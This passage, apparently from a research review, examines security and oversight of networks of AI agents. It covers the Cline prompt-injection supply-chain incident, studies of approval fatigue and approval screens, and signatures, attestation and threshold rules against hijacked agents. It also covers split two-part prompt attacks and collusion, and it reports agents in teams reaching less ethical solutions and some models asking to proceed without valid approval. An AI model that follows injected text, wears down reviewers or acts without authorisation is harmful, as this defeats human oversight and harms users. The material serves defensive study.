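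Proof checking gives the strongest assurance. If agents write a proof in a formal language, a program can confirm that every step follows from the ones before, whoever wrote them. This is why the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem doesn't depend on the honesty of the thousand agents behind it. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the intended one, and the checking software has to be sound, unlike the grader in Google DeepMind's experiment. Most office work can't be checked this way because it has no statement exact enough to prove.

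Staged release limits the harm from problems the other checks miss. The developer gives a new version to a small share of users, waits to see whether problems appear, and then widens the release. This requires a delay and requires every new version to go through the stages. An attack in February 2026 got around a release procedure of this general kind.

### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source programming agent with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up another agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports and requests, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the sorting agent could run commands on a temporary machine but couldn't change Cline's code.

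That sandbox was reasonable, except that the machine shared a cache (files that automated jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An outsider who got the agent to follow instructions in a bug report could plant altered files in the cache, and the nightly job would later load and run them. The nightly job held publishing tokens that also worked for Cline's ordinary releases.

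The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. Khan's account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), lists three later attempts to reach Cline, which produced only a ticket number. Khan published the details on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the sorting agent and began replacing its tokens.

One of those tokens let its holder publish on npm, the registry from which developers download JavaScript packages. Cline deleted the wrong npm token. Its staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. The next day, someone wrote anonymously to Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

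At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version, and the only addition to the package was an instruction in its settings that installed OpenClaw, the framework for personal agents, on the computer of anyone who installed the update. OpenClaw is a legitimate project, so the harm was small, but the same instruction could have installed almost anything. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes the blog grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

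That blog states as fact that the attacker got the token through the sorting agent, but Khan considers the agent only the most obvious way in and couldn't confirm that the attacker used it. Failed nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February suggest that somebody had tampered with the cache.

Cline told Khan that its production releases already required a maintainer's approval. But the token let the attacker publish to npm directly, so no maintainer saw the release. A check protects users only if every route to them goes through it. For the same reason, a staged rollout run by Cline wouldn't have helped, though one run by npm might have. If npm had offered the update to 5% of users first, and Cline had needed the same eight hours to respond, about 200 people would have downloaded it. But with so few users affected, Cline might have taken longer to notice.

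Comparing the package with its source code would have exposed the added instruction before anyone installed it. Cline later made this comparison for the releases it had published since December and found no other unauthorised version. It has stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and now publishes to npm only through a recorded job that links each version to its source. Users can protect themselves by staying on a version they know is good, as Khan advised, though they will then wait longer for security fixes.

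### How honest errors add up

A chain of agents can also produce a bad output without any attacker. Suppose a task has five steps, each done correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result. The chain succeeds 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. If a check after each step catches four in five errors, and someone corrects every error caught, each step goes wrong only 1% of the time and the chain succeeds 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of the time.

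The last column of the table replaces these checks with a single one at the end, which catches four in five wrong results.

| Steps | No checks | Check after every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 92% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 87% |

The single check does at least as well, which favours checking at the end. But catching four in five errors is probably harder at the end, because a wrong price is easier to notice on an invoice than in a finished budget that depends on it. Correcting the result may also mean repeating the whole chain, and an agent may already have sent an email or made a payment.

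These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors cluster on a few difficult tasks, fewer chains fail. In the extreme case, where every step fails on the same tasks, 95% of chains succeed without any checks. Dependence between the agents and their checkers is more worrying, because a checker that runs the same model may miss the mistakes that model tends to make. If it catches only one error in five, the five-step chain succeeds 82% of the time instead of 95%. The figures also assume that a check never rejects correct work, but the validator in Safin and colleagues' experiment often did.

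Sotiropoulos and colleagues' agentic list includes cascading failures, in which false signals pass through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations*, from FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, gives a hypothetical example in which a fraud-detection agent wrongly clears transactions and a payment agent then processes them. Neither source measures how often one agent's mistake carries over into the next agent's output, so the 95% per step is only an assumption.

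Some evidence suggests that the problem is common. OWASP moved misinformation from ninth to seventh place in its 2026 list of risks for language-model applications, and its definition of misinformation covers wrong output that leads an agent to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP considers misinformation one of the top threats based on actual incidents.

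### What people notice

Companies often give the final check to a person, but polished explanations can persuade people to approve harmful actions. The agentic list includes this risk as human-agent trust exploitation. Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much and check it too little, contributes to it. So does approval fatigue, in which people have clicked "approve" so often that they stop reading the requests.

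*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how often people notice that an agent is working against them. Each of the 303 participants did three tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. In one task, participants had to choose the best job candidate while a hidden note in a CV distorted the agent's ranking. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted "unsure" as noticing.

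Only 8.6% of participants who saw a general warning at the start noticed anything. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and a message that interrupted participants at suspicious output raised it to 25%. Even 25% may overstate how well the interruption would work in real use, because software would first have to recognise the output as suspicious. Technical specialists did slightly worse than other participants in all three groups. The differences are too small to show that expertise is a handicap, but it evidently gave little protection. Li and colleagues think that specialists judged the quality of the agent's work and took the process behind it for granted.

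Anthropic ran a larger experiment on fatigue, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and replaced one permission request per session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, a model that classifies each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

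The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the automatic check had let through, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the software were therefore also harder than average for people to spot, and adding the testers as a second layer helped less than their own success rate would suggest.

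Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published these results when it made the automatic check the default. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less reason to be careful. But they may not have been much less careful than real users, who approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

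Letting people set rules in advance can reduce the number of requests. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who weren't software professionals. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action, some relied on a model to review them, and some set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

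The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of unwanted actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the difficult decisions during the day. Fewer interruptions evidently don't guarantee more careful decisions, since participants themselves had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules.

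### What an approval screen leaves out

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the approval screen omits what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the tool is permitted, and the filename looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that the agent put raw invoices in the file several steps earlier.

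Hossain and colleagues showed 80 volunteers requests like this one on four kinds of screen. Half of the requests were harmful. The first screen briefly described the action. The second added the exact details, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but summed up the consequence in one statement, linked to the events behind it.

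| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Linked consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which also took them about twice as long to read. The further gain from organising it could be chance, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 20-point improvement to a result nearly four points worse. When the harm depended on several earlier steps, the two screens did equally badly, and people approved seven of 30 harmful requests on each. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary work, so real users would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

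The finance manager could have the same trouble with a request to pay the software supplier €4,000. The supplier is genuine and the amount is right, but the manager would also need to see that the account number came from a web page and differs from the one the company used last year.

### Twice the code and fewer comments

This suggests that companies would get into trouble if people reviewed less of what AI produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose technology chief asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests (proposed code changes) within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

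By the end, pull requests per developer had risen to 2.09 times their level in early 2025, and about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written changes. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took up much of the work, and their coverage rose from 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly.

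This is evidence against the fear that quality would collapse. It may also fit the experiments on fatigue, because if tired reviewers catch very few errors, ending their reviews does little harm. The company's tests and AI reviewers may also have caught the errors people no longer looked for, but the study can't separate these explanations.

But developers revert a change only if they notice a problem and decide to undo the change rather than patch it, so He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after AI-written changes. They found no sign of an unusual number. They acknowledge that both measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. Attacks are an even bigger gap, because a malicious change that works as advertised while quietly copying customer data gives nobody a reason to revert it, and reverting it later won't undo the leak.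 The company was also an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on AI tool spending.

Public projects show a similar lack of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, 79% of the accepted changes that people had made with AI received no outside review or comment.

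### Reviewing at machine speed

The obvious objection to human approval is that people can't keep up. One person would need more than nine hours to review 1,000 requests at 33 seconds each. Having an AI do the first review doesn't necessarily help. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and 14% more comments on each.

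Most supporters of output checks accept the objection and would ask people to review much less. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, in which referring everything is less safe than referring a selection. The study didn't test real reviewers.

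A rough calculation shows why selecting requests for review could help. Suppose agents make 1,000 requests a day and ten are harmful. A person who reviews them all would soon tire, and at the 5% rate from Anthropic's long sessions would probably catch one at most. If software picked out 50 requests that included eight of the harmful ones, the same person could examine these on the linked-consequence screen in under half an hour and, at the success rate that Hossain and colleagues measured, catch about six. Six is optimistic, because half the requests in that study were harmful, compared with eight in 50 here, but selection would still help even if the true number were much lower.

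The company could also have a person review a random sample of the remaining requests, which works well against repeated problems. If the person checks 5% of the requests, an agent that makes the same bad request 20 times has a 64% chance of having at least one checked. A bad request made only once has a 95% chance of going unchecked, so a large payment should never depend on sampling.

Reversible actions give people more time to check them. An agent can save an email as a draft or keep the old copy of a file it edits. The finance office can hold any payment to a new account for a day while paying familiar accounts immediately, so most of the work isn't delayed. None of this helps with leaked data, which nobody can take back. Outgoing information therefore has to be checked before it is sent, and software should do most of that checking.

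Reviewers also need evidence that the agent didn't write, because agents can pass on false alerts, as they did on Microsoft's platform. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to wear reviewers down with requests or give them harmless-looking summaries. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues based their consequence statements on recorded actions rather than the agent's own account. To check the payment to a new account, the finance manager could phone the supplier on a number from an old contract.

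The kind of decision people face also seems to matter. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the plan rejections are probably about quality rather than safety, but they suggest people still think about a plan when they have stopped reading commands.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who only oversee agents gradually lose the skills that oversight requires. It recommends measuring how well reviewers perform instead of assuming that a person's approval is enough. Anthropic's experiment suggests that a company could do this by occasionally slipping a harmless fake attack into the requests and seeing whether anyone stops it. If reviewers approve most of the fakes, the company can't count on them to stop a real attack.

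## What a valid signature proves about a compromised agent

People miss most attacks, but software can check a signature almost without error. The five positions differ on how useful that check is once an attacker has taken over the signing agent.

Defenders of verified identity think most failures begin with parties that nobody can identify or hold responsible. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" in which one attacker can run a swarm of cloned agents and plausibly deny doing so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying every agent to a verified person to prevent this.

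Critics worry more about compromised agents that everybody can identify. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) calls this threat the "hijacked authorized agent", which holds valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, writes that a "lying agent that signs with its own key signs its own lie". A signature could make things worse if other agents trust the attacker's messages as they would an honest agent's.

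### Four claims behind one signature

Suppose the finance office's researcher sends the validator a signed message with the supplier's new account number. The signature proves only that the researcher's key signed the message, though the validator might take it as support for four different claims.

| Claim | What can establish it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed the message | A signature | Steal the key or steer the agent that uses it |
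| The approved software produced it | Attestation | Put malicious text in the agent's context |
| The sender is entitled to say it | A policy | Steer a sender that is entitled |
| It is true | Evidence from outside the agent | Exploit records that are wrong or out of date |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested signing against two attacks on the same system. In this system, an orchestrator lists the requirements in a user's request, each with an exact quotation from the request and a condition that software can test. An intermediary passes the list to the other agents, and a program checks their final decision against it. In one attack, the intermediary altered a requirement before passing it on. In the other, the researchers added a line to the request before the orchestrator read it, for example to withdraw a requirement.

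The table shows how often the system acted against one of the user's real requirements.

| Model | Altered in transit, unsigned | Altered in transit, signed | Line added before signing, unsigned | Line added before signing, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79% | 0% | 42% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50% | 0% | 81% | 64% |
| gemma-4-12b | 92% | 0% | 100% | 97% |

Signing stopped the tampering completely because any change to the list invalidates the signature. But the system stopped working when the signature was invalid, so an intermediary could still prevent the user from getting anything done. Encrypted connections between neighbouring agents wouldn't have solved this problem, since the intermediary is a legitimate endpoint of those connections.

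Signing did little against the added line. Whenever the signed system broke a requirement in that test, the orchestrator had signed a list that was already wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two columns for gpt-oss-20b to variation in the agents' later answers. The gap doesn't show that signing helped, because both versions started from the same corrupted lists.

The models were small and the tasks were invented, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger models. Chen and colleagues also tried a program that checks the list before the orchestrator signs it. It blocked every harmful decision that the added lines had caused, but it also refused between 11% and 46% of harmless requests, depending on the model. Even that result overstates how well the program works, because the researchers took some of its word lists from the wording of the attacks.

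### What attestation can see

Attestation is a way to prove which software is running on a machine that the other party can't inspect. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to show that a developer really runs an advertised safety filter:

1. The machine loads the filter into a trusted execution environment, an area that hardware isolates from everything else, and computes a fingerprint of the code.
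2. The developer's agent runs inside this area, behind the filter.
3. When the agent answers a question, the platform signs a document containing the code's fingerprint and another fingerprint of the question and answer.
4. The user works out the expected fingerprint from the filter's public source code and compares the two.

If the developer changes a line of the filter, the code fingerprints no longer match. But a prompt injection adds the attacker's text to the agent's context without changing any code, so a hijacked agent produces the same code fingerprint as an uncompromised one.

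The signed document could also include a fingerprint of everything in the model's context. An investigator could then confirm that the model had been given a certain web page, but the fingerprint wouldn't show whether the page was malicious. *AI Identity* (2026) makes the general point that trusted hardware faithfully runs whatever code it receives and can't verify that an agent's intent is legitimate.

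Proof that a safety filter ran doesn't show that the filter worked. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one of the filters recognised only 54% of unsafe material. A dishonest developer could also study the public filter and find ways around it.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much protection each kind of check adds. They built a simulated network of organisations whose agents handle student records, then attacked it repeatedly, switching on one more check each time. They tried each attack up to 75 times, across five models. The table shows the percentage of attempts that failed.

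| Attack | No checks | Signature | + certificate | + attestation | + policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no key | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Certificate from an unknown authority | 53 | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Secretly replaced model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Altered standing instructions | 27 | 27 | 27 | 100 | 100 |
| Order to change another organisation's records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
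| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |

In these tests, attestation compared the agent's model, a selected tool and its standing instructions with approved versions. It caught every replaced model and altered set of instructions. The prompt injections were hidden in notes that the agent read as data, so the checks had no effect on them. About half of the injections failed because some models ignored them, but two of the five models never ignored them.

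Some of the figures for altered instructions are inferences from how the checks work, not measurements. The models are also old, so we can infer little about current ones from the 52%. The injection figure barely changed as the researchers added checks, and this is the more lasting result.

Comparing an agent's instructions with an approved copy should expose a worm like ClawWorm, which edits the victim's standing instructions. But OpenClaw also lets agents edit those instructions for legitimate reasons, so somebody would have to approve every change. In the simulation, Nguyen and Husain checked only the first agent that a request reached. In their released software, the report comes from the machine that runs the agent, so an attacker who controls that machine can falsify it.

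### Who may say what about whom

An agent that is running the correct software may still lack the right to make a particular claim. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) calls the right to make a claim about a given subject "standing". In its main example, a programming agent has to choose between two software packages, poolwarden and connreef. Poolwarden's publisher falsely states in the package's description that connreef's developers have frozen it and that poolwarden is its successor. The agent installs poolwarden, even though connreef has a more recent release and 69 times as many downloads.

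The publisher has a genuine account and hasn't broken into anything or given the agent an instruction. Any signature on its package is also genuine. In tests on 72 such pairs, the false claim succeeded every time without a signature and 69 times with one. In half the replies, the model cited the valid signature as a reason to believe the claim.

This supports the critics' worry about borrowed credit, but it doesn't show that signatures made the attack stronger. The attack already worked every time without a signature, so adding one couldn't raise its success rate, and a model's stated reason may not be what changed its answer.

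Louck and colleagues also tried labelling each description as a statement by its publisher, but the attack still worked all 72 times. A stronger label around the false sentence, stating that it was unverified and must not determine the choice, cut the successes to three. In at least one of those three, the agent mistook the label for an official warning about the honest package.

Louck and colleagues therefore check whether the publisher is entitled to make each claim. A publisher may describe its own package, but may make claims about somebody else's only if the platform has given it that role. A language model finds the claims in the text, and a simple lookup decides whether the publisher was entitled to make them. If it wasn't, software removes the sentence before the agent chooses. This stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had worked without the check, and changed none of 348 honest choices.

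On 13 other models, the attack worked about half the time without a defence. Removing the offending sentence prevented about 90% of those successful attacks. The advantage of this approach is that software can look up who owns a package, while it may be impossible to find out whether the developers have really abandoned it.

The rule would remove a true warning about a security flaw in another package unless the platform had authorised whoever wrote the warning. It also doesn't stop publishers from lying about their own products. In the finance office, the supplier is entitled to announce its own new bank account, so a false announcement from the supplier's hijacked agent would pass.

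### How many signers an attacker needs

Companies often require more than one approval for a risky action. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what such rules can guarantee among agents. It treats relaying a message, approving an action and carrying it out as separate powers. An agent that forwards an approval may have no right to sign one, and an agent that requests a payment may not be able to make the payment tool accept the request.

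Their main measure is the authority cut, the smallest number of signers whose compromise lets an attacker build a valid approval for a false claim. If Q is any set of signers who can together authorise an action, then

authority cut = the smallest |Q|

where |Q| is the number of signers in the set. The cut is one if a single signature is enough, and two if the rule requires any two of three. This assumes that the signers' keys are independent and that honest signers never approve an unsupported false claim.

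The experiments used pairs of tasks in which an agent saw the same claim, but the claim was true in one and false in the other. Nothing the agent could see distinguished them, so any change in its behaviour showed how much it relied on the claim rather than how well it detected lies. The results varied by the power involved:

- **Carrying messages.** Changing the route made little difference if the final message stayed the same. If agents along the way could rewrite it, the share of false claims acted on changed by anything from a 33-point fall to a 7-point rise, depending on the model.
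- **Showing authority.** In one study, authenticated approval made Claude Sonnet 5 and Nemotron 3 Super about 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to act on a false claim. It had a similar effect on true claims, so the models became more trusting without becoming more discerning. In another, showing only a verified identity had no effect on two models and made a third stop acting altogether.
- **Acting.** When the approval was invalid, Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick still asked to go ahead in just over half of the trials. GPT-5.4 and Claude almost never did. The payment tool's own check refused every request.

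Zhu and colleagues gave Llama false claims with varying numbers of compromised signers. Every claim led to an action when the number reached the authority cut, and none did below it. The gate could verify that the signatures were valid and sufficient, but not whether the claim was true. Only Llama passed the entry test for this experiment, which excluded some models for being too cautious, so the 100% rate is better evidence about the gate than about how models in general behave.

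Now suppose the finance office pays a new account only if two of three agents approve. One agent acts for the manager, one for purchasing and one for the legal department.

| Attack | Valid signatures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider sends forged approvals | 0 | Refused |
| An attacker controls the purchasing agent | 1 | Refused, unless another agent also approves |
| One false document misleads the purchasing and legal agents | 2 | Paid |

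The rule completely stops an outsider. An attacker who captures one agent can sign as often as they like, but the gate counts each signer only once. A false document is the easiest attack, because the attacker doesn't need to steal a key or control an agent. The authority cut is still two in that case, but its assumption about honest signers no longer holds.

A captured signer also weakens the rule more than the table suggests. Suppose each honest agent has a 20% chance of believing a false document, independently of the others. With no captured agents, at least two of the three approve it 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of the time. If the attacker controls one signer, only one of the other two has to be fooled. This happens 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time, compared with 20% for a single honest signer.

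Requiring all three signatures would lower the 36% to 4%, but any one agent could then block a legitimate payment. Even requiring two of three can stop agents from acting on true claims. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Claude acted on only 0.8% of them under that rule. It would probably be better for the signers to check different things. For example, the legal agent could compare the account number with the signed contract.

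### Evidence that the agent can't write

Ghosh's system, Proof-Carrying Messages, requires an agent to back up its claims with records it can't alter. A separate service holds the signing keys and logs the agent's tool calls and people's approvals. If the agent says a test passed, it has to attach the matching record. The recipient treats the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts the agent's own report as proof.

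Ghosh tested this on 926 messages, of which 712 contained lies. Plain A2A, which doesn't check such claims, accepted all 712. Ghosh's system accepted ten, rejected 626, and let the other 76 through with a warning that they were unproven. The ten it accepted all relied on outdated evidence. For example, a test had passed, but then somebody changed the code and the test failed.

Ghosh designed both the system and the benchmark, so attackers may find kinds of lies that the benchmark left out. A more basic limit of the system is that a log can prove only that an event happened. It could show that the researcher visited a web page and copied an account number from it, but the finance office would still need its own supplier records or a phone call to check whether the number is correct.

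### What identity still does after a takeover

Defenders of identity can concede nearly all of this and still reply, with good reason, that the critics' remedies need verified identities too. Deciding whether a publisher may discuss a rival's package requires knowing who the publisher is, and a two-of-three rule gives no protection if one attacker can sign as three agents. Ghosh's recipients must verify the signatures on the log's records before relying on those records.

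Signatures also make attacks harder, because an outsider can no longer just send a request and has to steal a key or influence a legitimate agent. This will stop some attackers, although the Drift breach showed that others can still succeed.

After a takeover, investigators can use signed records to decide which agent to examine first. Nguyen and Husain's log also records which model acted and which tool it called, although an attacker could delete the latest entries without detection. Investigators can still trace an action to an agent that was itself a victim. On Microsoft's platform, they would have traced the collection of a colleague's medical details to one such agent, an intermediary.

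Identity also makes it possible to cut off a compromised party quickly. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, attacks through a compromised partner organisation failed 37% of the time before the others could revoke it and 93% afterwards. Most of the remaining 7% were tests where the scoring models' verdicts were missing. But someone has to discover the compromise first, and the experiment didn't measure how long that takes.

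An agent should require a valid signature before considering a message, but should not treat the signature as a reason to believe it. Safin and colleagues write that "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". Their attacker, who had a stolen key, got past the signed token but not the policy check.

### What would settle the disagreement

The most useful experiment would run the same network with and without authentication, and test impersonation and takeover separately. Chen and colleagues have come close to this, as have Nguyen and Husain. Both studies found that authentication worked very well against outsiders or tampering but did little against text that misled a legitimate agent. Repeating the tests with current models, realistic work and attackers who adapt to the defences would show whether the difference holds outside a laboratory.

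Even a perfect experiment wouldn't show which problem deserves more money, because that depends on how common each attack is. With all of Nguyen and Husain's checks on, the share of attacks that failed rose from 20% to 100% for attacks by outsiders and from 51% to 52% for prompt injection. If half of all attacks came from outsiders and half were injections, the checks would raise the overall share that failed from about 36% to 76%. If only one in ten came from outsiders, that share would rise from about 48% to 57%. The overall improvement Nguyen and Husain report, from 43% to 84%, likewise depends on which 14 attacks they chose.

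Incident reports could supply the missing numbers if investigators consistently recorded whether the attacker had no valid credentials, stole some, or steered an agent that was using its own. They would need to classify each step separately, because an attack can change method partway through. The attacker in the Cline case may have steered an agent first, but certainly used a stolen token later. Recording when somebody noticed the attack and when revocation took effect would also show how much damage a faster response could have prevented.

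## Does the danger come from the network or from its members?

Such incident records would show how attackers get in, but not whether the damage was worse because several agents were involved. Some researchers think safe agents can form an unsafe network, so somebody has to test and govern the network as a whole. Others, many in the security industry, think most of these failures are familiar weaknesses of single agents, which sturdier models and ordinary security would fix.

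If the danger comes from the members, a company can test each agent once and reuse the result wherever that agent works. If it comes from the network, the company has to test combinations of agents, and ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more.

### What each side says

Yang and colleagues write that "safe agents can fail together." Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, thinks safety properties "often fail to compose" and cites a hacking group that split a cyber campaign among subagents to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic found that teams of agents in a simulated consultancy and software firm reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. It concluded that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, "must move beyond the single-agent assumption". Microsoft Research says tests on isolated agents can't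 reproduce the attacks on its platform.

On the other side, TechRadar's *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition* argues that "the fundamentals remain", namely least privilege, strong authentication and separation of duties. Techzine's *Securing agentic AI is still about getting the basics right* also emphasizes basics such as setting up agents' access properly and removing it afterwards. Neither article claims that today's controls are enough. TechRadar concedes that many of the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because an agent behaves neither like ordinary software nor like a human user. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, takes a middle position, sorting AI threats into those that existing controls can handle, those that need expanded controls, and those that need entirely new ones.

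In Anthropic's August experiments, Mythos 5 was better at judging other agents than the other models were, which gives some support to the hope for sturdier models.

### Four ways a network can matter

Both sides could be right about different failures. Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of effect by what would happen to a failure if the agents did not interact.

| Effect | Without the interaction | Example |
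|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Stays about the same | An agent gives a stranger its owner's emails |
| Amplified | Is still possible, but less likely or less harmful | A malicious picture passes from one agent to thousands |
| Created by combination | Disappears | Two harmless answers together reveal a secret |
| Defined only between agents | Has no meaning | Two voters secretly collude |

The agent called Ash gave a stranger its owner's emails without help from other agents. The image in *Agent Smith* could also make a single agent produce a harmful sentence, but the network spread the image much further. Interaction between agents can also make an attack last longer or give it access to more powerful tools.

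Permitted answers can reveal private information when combined. In a hospital, for example, one agent might be allowed to say which drug the patient in room 12 takes, and another to say who is in room 12. Anyone who gets both answers learns which drug a named person takes. Researchers can't study collusion by removing the other agents, because an agent can't collude with itself. They have to keep the group and change a relationship within it, for example by letting two voters exchange private messages in only half of the runs.

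An attack's route alone does not show whether the danger comes from the network. The false error messages that Triedman and colleagues used passed from an agent that read files to one that ran code, but a single agent with both tools might have run the same program. In that case, the network would only have made the route longer. A network can also make an attack less likely to succeed, as the validator did when it caught false approvals in Safin and colleagues' experiment.

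### What 44 evaluations compared

Yang and colleagues checked 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems for the necessary comparisons. Only six of the 21 that studied inherited or amplified effects compared the network with a single agent. The other 15 showed that an attack worked on a network, but not whether it would have worked just as well on one agent.

Of the 36 evaluations that studied at least one effect with no meaningful single-agent version, only 12 changed the relationship that was supposed to matter. The other 24 had a similar gap. The groups of 21 and 36 overlap because some evaluations studied several effects.

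These gaps weaken both positions, because anyone who cites one of the 15 studies as proof that networks are dangerous, or dismisses its result as an old weakness, is assuming how a single agent would have done. Other researchers will often find it hard to add the missing comparison later, since only 18 of the 44 evaluations report exactly how many agents they used.

42 of the 44 also kept the same members throughout, so even a careful comparison would leave out the effects of agents joining, leaving or returning under another name.

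### Why attack success rates don't match

A success rate from a study of single agents may not be comparable with one from a study of networks. Thirteen of the 44 evaluations calculate an attack success rate, but Yang and colleagues found that they count different events.

Suppose researchers attack a network of five agents ten times, and each agent receives four malicious messages per run. In six of the runs, two agents each obey one message, and the network makes a fraudulent payment. In the other four runs, one agent obeys one message but no payment follows. The same experiment then has at least four success rates:

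| What the researchers count | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which any agent obeys | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Runs that end in a fraudulent payment | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Agents that obey | 16 of 50 | 32% |
| Messages that an agent obeys | 16 of 200 | 8% |

Studies also differ in which attempts they include. Cohen and colleagues, for example, excluded failed retrievals. Including them would have lowered the figures for chains of 20 employees.

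A single success rate can also hide how far an attack got. Zhang and colleagues' worm never completed its harmful task on agents with restricted commands, so a rate based on that task would be zero, although most of those agents still passed the worm on. Yang and colleagues recommend stating what each rate counts and, for attacks that spread, measuring success at each stage.

### Splitting an attack in two

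Some experiments avoid these problems by changing one element of the attack or the network at a time. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tests an attack with two halves. One half is an innocent-looking phrase in the user's request, and the other is hidden in the template that a compromised outside agent adds to every job it receives. An orchestrator splits the request among different agents, so the halves meet only if the part with the phrase goes to the compromised agent.

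Arif and colleagues ran the system with neither half, with each half alone, and with both. They used three small open models and three network shapes: a star, a chain and a branching network without loops. With both halves present, the attack worked 23% to 33% of the time on average, depending on the model. After they optimised the placement of the halves and the routing, the success rate rose to 60% to 65%.

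The phrase alone rarely had any effect. The paper describes activations from either half alone as close to zero, but its results include some large exceptions. In one optimised set-up on Mistral-7B, the hidden text alone triggered the behaviour half the time and both halves together triggered it every time, which makes this case an amplified effect.

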